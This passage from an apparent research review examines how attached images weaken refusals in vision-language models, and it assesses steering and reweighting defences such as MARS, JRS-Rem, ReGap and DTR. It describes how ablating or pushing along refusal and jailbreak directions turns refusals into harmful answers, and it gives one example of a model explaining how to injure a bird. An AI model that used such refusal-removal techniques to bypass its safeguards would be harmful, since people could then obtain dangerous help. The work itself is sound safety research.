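In the audit's text-only condition, the model received the same prompt without its image, and the team kept only prompts the model refused. If the text contains the harmful request, this is a good test of what an image's presence does, because the model refuses the request without an image and answers it when one is attached.

But the team doesn't state that the harmful request was always in the text. The prompts come from four collections, and one of them, FigStep, puts the request in the image. A typical FigStep image shows a harmful title above an empty numbered list, and the text asks the model to fill in the items. Two others, HADES and MM-SafetyBench, also have versions where the text is neutral and the harmful content is in the image. The team doesn't specify which versions they used.

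When a model receives only the text "fill in the list", it has no harmful request to refuse. It may reply "I'm sorry, but I can't see an image", which a phrase list would count as a refusal. Subtracting the direction that signals the presence of an image could produce the same reply. On FigStep, subtraction raised refusals from 0.409 to 0.655 across all 15 combinations, but some of that increase may come from replies about a missing image rather than from safety refusals. Reading the replies would show how much.

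The audit measures the effect of an image being present. It doesn't isolate the effect of harm that appears only in the image, because even its FigStep results compare an image with no image rather than a harmful image with a safe one.

The selection of prompts also limits what the audit can show about images in general. The model refused every prompt without an image, so attaching one could only lower the refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues' blank-canvas experiments were not restricted to such prompts. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-12B agree with the audit, but in the commercial models that refused more with the canvas, the offset may push towards refusal.

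### A direction from refusal to jailbreak

Wei and colleagues also measured the shift that an image causes, but along a direction that they computed from inputs with images. They took harmful requests with images, separated those that the model refused from those that it answered, and subtracted the averages:

d = (mean over answered − mean over refused), scaled to length one

The jailbreak-related shift is the component along d of the change an image causes, s = (h(text, image) − h(text))·d. Dividing s by the length of that change gives the cosine between the change and d. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle and late layers, this cosine tended to be above 0.3 when the model answered a harmful request and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

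That separation is partly a result of how d was computed, which was by comparing answered and refused requests. But a direction from HADES also worked on other collections. Directions computed separately from three collections and three kinds of image had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7 at layer 19.

Their defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts s·d from the last token's activation when the cosine is above 0.2. The result has the same component along d as the text-only run:

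(h(text, image) − s·d)·d = h(text)·d

This is another copying test. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success on HADES requests with generated pictures fell from 77.3 to 12.2 percent. Scores on three general tests of vision barely changed, probably because few harmless inputs crossed the threshold. In the reverse experiment, pushing the activations along d turned 67.7 to 80.1 percent of refusals into harmful answers. Much of the image's effect on typed requests therefore seems to come from shifting the activations along d, at least in this model.

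The content of the image also mattered. When Wei and colleagues added less noise to HADES pictures, so that more of the harmful scene was visible, both the shift along d and attack success rose. For a given request, pictures that matched the text more closely also produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. CMRM's account, in which even a meaningless image causes most of the loss of safety, doesn't cover this effect of content. A relevant harmful picture seems to push the model further towards answering than noise does. We would expect the opposite if the picture mainly strengthened the text refusal signal.

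JRS-Rem helped less in LLaVA-1.5-7B when the text was neutral and the harm was in the image. Attack success on these HADES prompts fell from 67.0 to 35.3 percent, compared with a fall from 66.8 to 9.2 percent in ShareGPT4V-7B. The text-only run for these prompts contains no harmful request, so copying its component won't necessarily restore a refusal of harm. The model may instead reply that it doesn't know which activity the user means, which would also lower attack success.

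Because d comes from inputs with images, these results don't show that a text-derived direction accounts for the effect. One could test this by measuring the cosine between −d and the difference in activations between refused and answered harmful text, then repeating JRS-Rem with that text direction in place of d.

### Removing the shift without touching the refusal direction

Guo and colleagues asked whether the part of the shift perpendicular to the refusal direction also matters. They took harmful requests in several modalities, subtracted the text version's activation from that of each other version, and averaged the differences. They then removed the average's component along the refusal direction r, which left a vector g perpendicular to r.

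As inputs moved further from text along g, attack success rose, and so did the overlap described earlier between refused and answered requests. Subtracting a fixed multiple of g at every layer generally lowered attack success, but large multiples damaged the model's general abilities.

The subtraction can't change the component along r at the layer where it takes place, because g is perpendicular to r. But the team found that the component rose in later layers, much more for harmful inputs than for benign ones. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same kind of interaction in text models, where intervening on one direction changed the component along a perpendicular one in later layers. An image could therefore suppress a refusal by disrupting the computation that would have raised the refusal component, without lowering that component directly.

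ReGap uses this response to decide how strongly to correct each input. It first subtracts a small amount of g and measures how much the component along r rises at a later layer. If the rise exceeds a threshold, ReGap applies the stronger of two corrections. On Omni-SafetyBench image prompts, ReGap lowered attack success from 82.1 to 17.1 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 86.4 to 30.6 percent in MiniCPM-o-4.5, and from 83.8 to 48.5 percent in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Scores on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of visual reasoning, rose slightly in all three. The reductions in attack success were sometimes much smaller on other prompts. On MM-SafetyBench, MiniCPM-o-4.5's rate fell only from 69.8 to 65.4 percent.

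These results on image prompts are better than ShiftDC's, which suggests that the perpendicular part of the shift matters at least as much as the part along r. But g may contain more than an image offset. The team computed g only from harmful requests, and r compares refused harmful text with answered harmful text. Making g perpendicular to r therefore removes the refusal signal but can leave the harmfulness signal. If the harmfulness signal is weaker for an image than for the equivalent text, g will point partly away from harmfulness. Subtracting g will then add harmfulness back, and this might be why the model refuses.

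Computing g from harmless requests in text and image form would avoid this problem, since neither version would contain harm. The study also lacks a random control of matched size. Harmful and benign inputs responded differently, which is some evidence against general disruption, but the two groups came from different datasets and may differ in other ways.

### When the refusal signal appears

All of these methods treat the shift as a change in position. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a refusal signal develops from layer to layer. It converts the last token's activation at each layer into scores for every word in the vocabulary, then measures how closely those scores match a list of words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". The list was built from replies to harmful prompts with images, so this is not a text-derived direction. The match with refusal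 words can also change separately from the decision to refuse.

For direct harmful requests, the signal was strong with or without a generated image. For indirect jailbreak requests, it was weaker and peaked in later layers, and adding a generated image delayed the peak further. Requests whose signal peaked later were more likely to succeed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model first has to combine the text and the image into a single request, which leaves fewer layers in which to respond to the harm.

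Their explanation would also fit the weak signal that Wang and colleagues found when they split a request between modalities. However, late peaks are only correlated with attack success. Indirect requests may be harder to recognise as harmful, which could independently delay the signal and help the attack succeed. The direct requests are also evidence against the simplest version of the offset account, because if the mere presence of an image suppressed refusal, it should have weakened the signal for direct requests too.

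In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the signal still distinguished harmful MM-SafetyBench prompts from ordinary image questions, with an AUC of 0.997. For FigStep images, the AUC was 0.846. The harmless questions came from a different test set, MM-Vet, and look quite unlike the attacks, so some of this accuracy may reflect the format of the prompts. Multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29, where the signal was strongest, by 1.1 raised refusals from 33 to 47 on harmless requests that contained alarming words and came with a benign image. Those layers can therefore influence refusals when an image is present, but changing all their weights affects much more than the refusal signal, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal caused the increase.

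## Does amplifying the text direction make models refuse harmful pictures?

Amplifying a text-derived refusal direction makes several VLMs refuse many more harmful pictures, and most of these models refuse only a few more safe ones. The main evidence comes from *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, in which D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini develop a method called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). MARS needs harmful text and some meaningless images, but no harmful pictures.

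### Scaling the push by the input's own signal

The team started with 100 harmful instructions from MaliciousInstruct and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. They kept the harmful instructions that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, then subtracted the average activations at the last token before the reply. This is the usual contrast, so the direction mixes harmfulness with refusal. They scaled it to length one and steered with

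h′ = h + α(h·r̂)r̂

This doubles the activation's component along r̂ when α = 1 and removes it, as ablation does, when α = −1.

A fixed addition, like the one Wang and colleagues made to divided requests, pushes every input by the same amount, so it can make a model refuse a picture that had produced no refusal signal. The MARS team's rule pushes each picture in proportion to the signal already present. A picture with a component of 4 gets twice the push of one with a component of 2, and a picture with a component of zero gets no push.

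The rule is a weaker test if all pictures have large components. Suppose safe pictures have components of about 9 and harmful ones about 12. The rule then gives both a large push, much as a fixed addition would. Even a fixed addition would probably make a model refuse more harmful pictures than safe ones, because some harmful pictures are already close to causing a refusal.

The team first tested the rule by asking three VLMs to caption pictures from ViSU, a set of paired safe and unsafe pictures in 20 categories. They steered one layer at a time with α = 1. At the vast majority of layers, the models refused more unsafe pictures than safe ones. The refusal rate for unsafe pictures peaked at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL 8B, layer 19 in InternVL3.5 8B and layer 31 in Gemma 3 4B. But steering at some layers also caused many refusals of safe pictures, and at layer 10 Gemma 3 refused 96.4 percent of them.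 Larger values of α generally raised refusals of both groups and lowered scores on MMMU-Pro. In Gemma 3, however, refusals of unsafe pictures had already fallen at α = 2.

### Moving the zero point

To find out why safe pictures moved towards refusal, D'Incà and colleagues compared Gemma 3's activations for 100 safe and 100 unsafe pictures. Both groups had large components along the refusal direction. The team measured how well the direction told them apart with a separation score:

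Sep = (mean cos(h, r̂) over unsafe pictures) − (mean cos(h, r̂) over safe pictures)

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

This does not necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that attaching an image moves activations away from refusal. They measured the change from the same prompt without an image, while the separation score uses the activation's position relative to zero, so a component could fall from 14 to 10 when an image is attached and still be large. The two studies also tested different models, and a blank canvas makes some models refuse more and others less.

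To correct for the shift that any image causes, the MARS team ran the model on 128 randomly coloured images, averaged the activations, and subtracted that average, μ, from each picture's activation. The coloured images cause much of this shift but depict nothing harmful or safe. After this step, which the team calls re-centring, the separation score rose across layers in all three models.

The team says that re-centring recovers structure that was missing from the original activations. In fact, the difference between the two groups along r̂ is the same before and after:

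(h_unsafe − μ)·r̂ − (h_safe − μ)·r̂ = (h_unsafe − h_safe)·r̂

Suppose the coloured images have an average component of 10 along r̂, a safe picture has 9 and a harmful one has 12. Re-centring subtracts the average, which leaves the two pictures at −1 and 2, still 3 apart. If the original activations have length 100 and the re-centred ones have length 10, the cosines with r̂ change from 0.09 and 0.12 to −0.1 and 0.2. The separation score rises from 0.03 to 0.3 because the cosine divides by length and the re-centred activations are shorter.

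The information about harm was therefore already there. Re-centring helps because it puts zero between the two groups, so amplification no longer pushes both towards refusal.

### The gate, the step and the layer

The full method adds a gate. MARS computes the re-centred component p = (h − μ)·r̂ at the last token before the reply, and pushes the activation towards refusal only if p is positive.

The size of the push depends on R, the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for answered prompts. The team multiplies the vector p·r̂ by R/(p + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since p nearly cancels, the result is

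h′ = h + R r̂ if p > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

The first version scaled the push by the picture's signal, but the final version uses that signal almost entirely to decide whether to apply the push. For example, a picture with p = 0.1 gets the full push. MARS also leaves the image offset in the activation and uses it only as a reference point, whereas Guo and colleagues subtract part of the offset from the activation.

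The team describes R as the radius of a "trust region" that keeps the activation within a familiar range. But the push follows r̂, which may not point towards either text average. Suppose the answered and refused text averages lie at 0 and 5 along r̂, and a picture lies at 2 but is 12 units from both in other dimensions. Then R = √(2² + 12²) ≈ 12.2, and the push moves the picture to 14.2, almost three times as far along r̂ as refused text. If the model refuses after such a push, we can't tell whether the picture's own signal was nearly strong enough to cause a refusal.

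MARS makes this change in a single layer, at all token positions in the prompt and at the first generated token. It chooses the layer by adding three scores:

- how closely the refusal direction matches one computed from a second set of text prompts
- how accurately the nearest text average classifies new prompts as safe or unsafe
- how far safe text lies on the safe side of the midpoint between the averages

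The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26 across five models. In each of the three models in the sweep, refusals of unsafe pictures had peaked at a layer other than the chosen one.

The results depend heavily on which layer is steered. When the team left out the second score, the procedure picked a different layer in Molmo2 8B, and refusals of unsafe pictures fell from 68.1 to 12.3 percent. Someone who had tested only that layer might have concluded that the text direction barely transfers to pictures. Steering every layer was worse, with Molmo2 and Gemma 3 refusing less than 1 percent of unsafe pictures and scoring lower on MMMU-Pro.

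### Captioning safe and unsafe pictures

The next table gives the percentage of ViSU pictures that each model refused to caption, with unsafe pictures first and safe ones second.

| Model | No steering | MARS | MARS without re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 0.1 | 43.3 / 1.3 | 26.4 / 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 / 0.1 | 68.1 / 7.3 | 97.1 / 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 10.3 | 72.8 / 63.9 |
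| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 / 0.1 | 78.5 / 2.2 | 97.9 / 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 / 0.1 | 51.1 / 0.6 | 66.4 / 5.3 |

Molmo2's results are the clearest evidence that pictures produce a signal along the text direction. Without re-centring, the model refused nearly everything, which suggests that the push is almost always enough to make it refuse. With re-centring, it refused 68.1 percent of unsafe pictures and 7.3 percent of safe ones, so the gate probably opened in about the same proportions. These estimates are rough because re-centring also changes R, but a gate that didn't depend on what the pictures show would be very unlikely to produce such a difference.

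The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL refused unsafe pictures 83 percentage points more often than safe ones without re-centring, and 76 points more often with it. Without re-centring, the gate may already have been closed for most safe pictures. Or it may have opened for nearly all pictures, and information in other directions may have brought the unsafe ones closer to refusal. In that case, the picture's component along r̂ would have little to do with the gap. The shares of safe and of unsafe pictures that opened the gate would distinguish these explanations, but the team reports only refusals.

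The experiments also lack a control that amplifies a matched random direction. General disruption probably doesn't explain the refusals, since a damaged model would rarely produce an apology by chance. But the control would show how much of the effect depends on the text-derived direction.

Re-centring needs few images. With 8 coloured images instead of 128, Qwen3-VL refused 77.8 percent of unsafe pictures and 2.0 percent of safe ones. MARS also worked to some extent in LLaVA-1.5-13B, although that model refused only 33 of the 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts. A direction computed from those 33 prompts raised its refusal rate for unsafe pictures by 28.1 percentage points from near zero.

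Captioning an unsafe picture can be legitimate, so these results are more useful as a test of whether the direction responds to harmful pictures than as a measure of safety.

### Requests to carry out what the image shows

D'Incà and colleagues also used neutral prompts that ask the model to act on an image. On the HADES test set, they asked for details of how to perform the activity in the image. HADES images combine a harmful scene with written words, so either could cause a refusal. The table compares the percentage of replies that contained a stock refusal phrase with the percentage judged safe by Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

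| Model | Refused, no steering | Refused, MARS | Judged safe, no steering | Judged safe, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9 | 59.2 | 37.4 | 82.1 |
| Molmo2 8B | 17.2 | 95.8 | 41.0 | 97.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 16.7 | 88.3 | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.0 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.3 | 99.5 | 91.2 | 99.8 |

(A second table in the paper gives 92.0 percent refusals for Molmo2 with MARS, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

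When the text contained the original harmful request instead of the neutral prompt, the unsteered models refused 76.6 to 96.5 percent of the time. With MARS, every model except Gemma 3 refused the neutral prompt at least that often.

Video-SafetyBench is a better test of depicted harm. The team used its prompts that pair an unsafe video with benign-looking text, such as a request to explain how to replicate the actions shown. MARS raised the refusal rate from 28.8 to 88.2 percent in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2 to 78.2 percent in Qwen3.5, and from 28.8 to 69.2 percent in Molmo2 (67.8 percent in the paper's breakdown by category). In InternVL3.5, the rate rose only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent, although that model had refused most unsafe pictures when asked for captions.

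One prompt asked how to achieve "the bird's condition shown in the video". Unsteered Molmo2 gave instructions for wrapping wire around a bird's neck and chest. With MARS, it declined to explain how to injure animals and mentioned that the bird seemed to be in distress, which suggests that it used the video when it refused. But the explanation in a steered refusal isn't reliable evidence of what the model recognised, because adding a refusal direction can itself put words about harm into a reply, as it did when Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous.

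None of these request tests includes matching safe images or videos, so a model that refused every neutral request with an image attached would get a perfect score. ViSU includes safe pictures, but its only request is for captions. Asking for the steps of the activity shown in both the safe and unsafe pictures of each ViSU pair would combine a meaningful request, depicted harm and a safe comparison.

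### Stock phrases and lost accuracy

The refusal rates are based on matching replies against a list of 15 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for harmless prompts, where the question is whether the model refused rather than whether its reply was harmful. In its tests on fine-tuned Gemma models, a Llama Guard classifier usually undercounted such refusals. However, phrase matching works only if models refuse in predictable wording, and steering along a refusal direction can change the wording as well as the decision to refuse.

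The HADES results suggest that it matters whether replies are checked for refusal phrases or judged for safety. In Qwen3-VL, MARS raised the share of replies containing a refusal phrase by 36 percentage points, but the share judged safe by less than 8. At least 30 percent of the unsteered replies were judged safe without containing a refusal phrase. Some of these were probably softer refusals or harmless answers that MARS replaced with an apology. In InternVL3.5, 88.3 percent of the steered replies contained a refusal phrase but the classifier judged only 79.8 percent safe, so at least 8.5 percent contained a refusal phrase and were still judged unsafe.

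Stock phrases such as "I cannot" are less likely to inflate the counts for safe captions, because ordinary captions rarely contain them by accident. The unsteered models used them for at most 0.5 percent of safe pictures.

But a model that refuses few safe pictures with MARS can still do worse on other harmless tasks. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6 percent of safe ViSU pictures with MARS, yet its accuracy fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent on the MMMU test and from 35.6 to 24.5 percent on MMMU-Pro. The other four models' scores barely changed. MARS does nothing when the gate is closed, so the gate must have opened for at least 12.6 percent of the MMMU questions. The team attributes the loss to modest over-refusal, but losing a quarter of the correct answers is substantial. Exam questions about diagrams and charts may shift the activations in a way that coloured images don't correct for.

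### Whether the model normally uses the signal

The MARS results show that harmful pictures can produce a signal along a direction computed from text, and that amplifying this signal can cause later layers to produce a refusal. They don't show that the unmodified model refuses pictures in this way. Qwen3-VL originally refused 14.2 percent of unsafe pictures, and amplifying the text direction raised the rate to 78.5 percent. That increase could have occurred even if the original refusals came from an entirely separate path.

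Some results suggest that the unmodified models make little use of the signal. Unsteered Molmo2 refused 0.2 percent of unsafe pictures, although the gate probably opened for most of them. Unsteered Gemma 3 captioned nearly every safe picture, even though images produced large components along r̂. So a large component isn't enough to cause a refusal, at least in that layer.

The team concludes that current models underuse substantial safety capabilities. That may be true for requests to hurt an animal in a video, but for captions, the models may simply recognise harmful content and describe it as asked. The direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, so a positive p could mean either that the model recognises the picture as harmful or that it is partway towards refusing.

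When Guo and colleagues applied a correction perpendicular to the refusal direction, the refusal component in later layers rose more for harmful inputs the model had originally answered than for those it had refused. This gives some support to the idea of an underused signal.

### Steering strengths fitted on text

A text direction can transfer to pictures even when a rule for using it does not. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, developed a defence for text models that adjusts its push to each prompt. It uses a refusal direction computed from refused and answered harmful prompts, and a second direction computed from answered harmless and answered harmful ones. The strength of the refusal push is

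λ = w·(position along the refusal direction) + b

AdaSteer fits w and b so that prompts further from refusal generally get a stronger push towards it. A similar formula for the second direction pushes harmless prompts back towards an answer. Across seven kinds of text jailbreak, AdaSteer raised the average share of attacks that failed from 41.4 to 91.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3 to 85.9 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

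The MARS team applied AdaSteer to VLMs, where it had little effect on ViSU captions. Refusals of unsafe pictures rose most in Qwen3-VL, from 14.2 to 18.6 percent, and stayed at 0.2 percent in Molmo2. The image offset is a plausible reason. If every picture moves the activation towards refusal, a formula fitted on text will steer too weakly because the activation already appears close to refusal.

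AdaSteer did better on requests for action in some models. On HADES, it raised refusals from 65.3 to 92.4 percent in Qwen3.5 but lowered them from 17.9 to 11.4 percent in Gemma 3. On MM-SafetyBench, where the images include written phrases, Qwen3.5 refused 80.0 percent of requests with AdaSteer and 76.9 percent with MARS. Steering strengths fitted on text can therefore work with images in some models. AdaSteer also steers all layers and uses different directions from MARS, so the lack of re-centring may not be the only reason for its weaker overall results.

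### Turning down image tokens

Steering adds a refusal signal from outside. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, instead used a text-derived direction to decide which image tokens to weaken. Their method, DTR, gives each image token a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the token unchanged and 0 removes its influence. With the refusal direction pointing towards refusal, as in the rest of this report, DTR looks for the weights w that minimise

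−h(w)·r̂ + λ‖h(1) − h(w)‖

h(w) is the last token's activation with the weighted image, and h(1) is its activation with the original image. The first term favours weights that raise the refusal component, and the second penalises large changes to the activation. DTR computes r̂ from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts, takes about four optimisation steps per input, and can remove the lowest-weighted tokens entirely.

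DTR could move harmful HADES prompts much further towards refusal than harmless image questions from MM-Vet. It adds no refusal vector, so the increase has to come from how the model processes the text and the remaining parts of the image. This makes DTR a more natural test than MARS of whether the model can refuse based on its input.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, DTR cut attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 71.3 to 6.4 percent for generated pictures and from 75.5 to 5.5 percent for rendered text. On JailbreakV-28K prompts with blank images, it cut attack success from 47.3 to 7.3 percent. A blank image contains no harmful content, so in that case DTR must mainly be undoing the effect of the image's presence.

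For harmful pictures with neutral text, attack success could have fallen without the model refusing more often, because GPT-4o judged only whether each reply was harmful. If DTR removed the parts of a picture that show a bomb, the input would no longer show what the user wanted to build. The model might then give a harmless answer, which would count as a successful defence.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps separate these effects. They ranked the image tokens by weight and removed the top or bottom 20 or 50 percent. Removing low-weight tokens led to more explicit refusals. Removing high-weight tokens tended to produce harmless replies without a refusal, as we would expect if those tokens contain the content of the request. DTR mostly weakens the low-weight tokens, so at least some of its effect probably comes from real refusals. In one example, the prompt showed a grenade and asked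 how to make the object in the picture. The model declined to give instructions for an "explosive device", so it could still recognise the object.

Tests of ordinary vision are less informative here because DTR changes the weights very little for harmless questions. In a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, DTR left the MM-Vet recognition score at 50.3 but lowered the mathematics score from 29.2 to 23.8. These scores don't show how well the model recognizes what is in a picture after DTR has reweighted it for a harmful request. One could test that by keeping the weights chosen for the harmful request, changing the text to "What is in the image?", and checking whether the model still names the grenade.

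## Does removing text-derived safety signals stop refusals of harmful pictures?

Removing text-derived safety signals stops some refusals of harmful pictures, but most remain. When Li and colleagues silenced the neurons behind refusals of harmful text in ten VLMs, the average refusal rate for harmful pictures fell from 65 to 46 percent. That experiment targeted individual neurons, and we found no study that ablates a text-derived refusal direction, counts how many refusals stop when only the image is harmful, and compares the result with a random control.

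### The closest test of a direction

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) came closest to testing this in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* They computed a difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless text prompts and removed it from the language backbone of a VLM they call Vision-Instruct. Attack success on 500 HADES prompts rose from 3.4 to 61.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent when they removed a random direction instead.

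Those prompts paired the HADES images with harmful text, so the model could have refused them because of the text alone. Han and colleagues also tested harmful text with a benign image and concluded that the effect depends on the text, not on what the image shows.

The control for visual harm was 200 unsafe prompts from VLGuard, a safety dataset for VLMs. Unsafe replies rose from 3 to 15 percent, or 24 more replies, while the random direction left the rate near 3 percent. This increase doesn't measure how many refusals stopped, because some refusals may have become harmless answers, which aren't counted, and some of the new unsafe replies may have replaced safe answers rather than refusals. The HADES result did not reproduce on FigStep, where the image contains the written request.

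The intervention was also stronger than ablation. Han and colleagues used

h′ = h − λ(h·v̂)v̂

with λ = 4 for this model, so a component of 7 becomes −21, where ordinary ablation (λ = 1) would leave zero. That pushes the model well past zero towards compliance, which could stop a refusal that the direction had no part in causing.

The random control has the opposite problem because it matches only the length of the vector, so it changes the activations much less. The size of the change can matter a lot. In a separate test on the vision encoder, Han and colleagues found that removing a direction computed from harmful and benign images raised unsafe replies from 3.5 to 7.5 percent, while random changes of the same size raised them to 32 percent. The 12-point rise on VLGuard is therefore suggestive at best.

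### Finding the neurons behind text refusals

Li and colleagues studied neurons instead of directions. They define a neuron as a single number inside the language backbone, such as one channel of an MLP at one layer. Each model has roughly a million neurons, so they first looked for those whose activity differs between refused and answered prompts, then tested which of them affect refusal.

For text, they started with 900 harmful queries and 900 harmless ones. They kept the harmful queries that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, trained a linear classifier on each part of each layer, and scored every neuron partly by

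d = (mean on refused harmful − mean on answered harmless) / pooled standard deviation

This left about 2,000 candidates per model, of which they tested at most 500 in each round. They argue that their labels capture what the model does rather than what the prompt contains. But they had dropped the harmful queries that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused, so the model refused every remaining harmful query and answered every remaining harmless one. A high score can therefore reflect either harmfulness or refusal, as it can with the usual refusal direction.

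The second step tests whether a neuron affects refusal. Li and colleagues fixed one candidate at its average value on safe queries and measured how far the probability of a refusal opening fell across 250 harmful queries. They did the same with 300 control neurons and computed

Z = (average fall for the candidate − average fall for the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

Suppose fixing a control neuron lowers the refusal probability by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A candidate that lowers it by 1.1 points then has a Z of 5. The team kept candidates whose effect remained significant after a correction for testing hundreds of neurons.

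To find backup neurons, the researchers silenced every confirmed neuron and repeated the whole search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. A single round would have missed 22 to 62 percent of the neurons found, depending on the model. The search probably stopped too early in some models. The third round still found 30 neurons in Gemma-4-31B and 25 in the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, so undiscovered backups may have sustained the remaining refusals.

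The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, averaging 88. Most were in the MLPs of the middle layers. Silencing them together raised perplexity by at most 7.4 percent and changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad text exam, by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

### The search on pictures

The team then ran the same search on 2,417 harmful pictures and 2,417 safe ones, always with the neutral request to list the steps of the activity. They searched one more part of each layer than they had for text, and found 40 neurons across the ten models, between 0 and 9 in each. Gemma-4-31B had none, although it refused more than 90 percent of the harmful pictures by phrase count.

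Li and colleagues conclude that visual safety is "diffuse" at the level of single neurons. This would explain the low counts, because the search tests one neuron at a time. If 200 neurons each contributed a little to a refusal, fixing any one of them might have no more effect than fixing a control neuron.

However, the few visual neurons found had large effects on pictures like those used in the search. Silencing them reduced refusals of held-out pictures by 2.8 to 40 points, with a median of 17. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing a single neuron reduced refusals by 40 points and barely changed perplexity. Silencing visual neurons had no overall effect on VISAFE-EVAL, which uses different pictures, and seven of the eight models with such neurons changed by less than 4 points.

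The team suggests that these neurons respond to surface features of the pictures used in the search, 82.5 percent of which came from one collection, BeaverTails-V. That is plausible, but a mechanism that depends so heavily on one neuron isn't diffuse. The main problem may be that the search didn't find visual neurons that work across collections.

### Silencing text neurons

The main comparison uses the 472 harmful intents in VISAFE-EVAL. Li and colleagues silenced each model's text neurons and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The harmful-text figures are averages over eight conditions, one without an image and seven with various images. The harmful-picture figures come from harmful pictures paired with the neutral request. The share lost is the drop in the refusal rate divided by the original rate.

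| Model | Harmful text: refused before | Fall in points | Share lost | Harmful picture: refused before | Fall in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8% | 72.0 | 85% | 62.1% | 24.5 | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93.0% | 87.0 | 94% | 56.3% | 26.3 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.3% | 11.1 | 11% | 89.2% | 14.5 | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.0% | 27.0 | 28% | 88.7% | 25.6 | 29% |
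| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% | 8.0 | 8% | 93.4% | 32.7 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 97.9% | 40.0 | 41% | 50.8% | 9.2 | 18% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.3% | 43.1 | 49% | 57.8% | 13.6 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.3% | 48.9 | 55% | 55.4% | 24.3 | 44% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.4% | 26.7 | 27% | 89.1% | 26.4 | 30% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 72.5% | 65.0 | 90% | 10.4% | −0.2 | none |

On average, refusals fell by 43 percentage points for harmful text and 20 for harmful pictures. The gap is smaller in relative terms, with models losing an average of 49 percent of their refusals for text and 28 percent for pictures. GLM refused too few pictures for its result to be informative. In each of the other nine models, removing the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful pictures, by 9 to 33 points. This is the best evidence so far that a mechanism found using only text helps cause refusals of pictures.

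Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect. Refusals of harmful pictures rose by 5 points on average, but the change ranged from a fall of 6.9 points in InternVL3.5-14B to a rise of 24 points in Qwen3-VL-2B. For harmful text, the average change was about 1 point. But most models had only a handful of visual neurons silenced, compared with dozens of text neurons, so this comparison is weak evidence of how important each kind of neuron is.

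The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In four of the ten, silencing the text neurons removed a larger share of picture refusals than of text refusals, though sometimes only slightly larger. The difference was largest in Qwen3.5-9B, which lost 35 percent of its picture refusals but only 8 percent of its text refusals.

That could happen even if Qwen3.5-9B relies on its text neurons no more for pictures than for text. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces a signal of 12 as text and 6 as a picture. If the text neurons supply 4 in both cases, silencing them leaves 8 for the text, which the model still refuses, and 2 for the picture, which it now answers. The share of refusals lost also depends on how close each signal was to the threshold, so it is a poor measure of how much of the signal passes through the neurons.

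The text effect also varies by test. Silencing the neurons lowered refusals by an average of 19 points on text queries held out from the search, about the same as for pictures, and by an average of 10 points on the Do-Not-Answer questions. These sets contain different requests, and Li and colleagues give no baseline refusal rates for them. So 43 against 20 is still the fairest comparison, because both figures come from the same intents.

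Attached images may account for some of the 43 points, because in the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, refusals of typed requests were much easier to remove when an image was attached. Without an image, judged refusals fell by only 0.13 times as much as stock refusal phrases did. Stock phrases can't fall by more than 100 points, so judged refusals fell by at most about 14. The average fall across all eight conditions was 40 points, so the average with an image attached must have been about 44 points or more.

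### Gaps in the comparison

A stricter test would silence the same number of random neurons together. Li and colleagues used random neurons to test candidates individually, but their main comparison doesn't include a random group. The small changes in perplexity and MMLU accuracy suggest that general damage doesn't cause most of the effect.

The replacement values are a more serious problem. The team found the text neurons with text queries, so the safe averages used as replacements probably come from text too. Silencing the neurons could then also cancel the effect of attaching any image, and refusals could fall for safe pictures as well. Comparing refusal rates for safe pictures with the neutral request before and after the intervention would show whether this happens.

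The text neurons could also play a larger role than the fall in refusals suggests. Some of the counted refusals may have been only complaints that the activity was unclear, and removing a signal about harm probably wouldn't change those.

### Removing groups of directions

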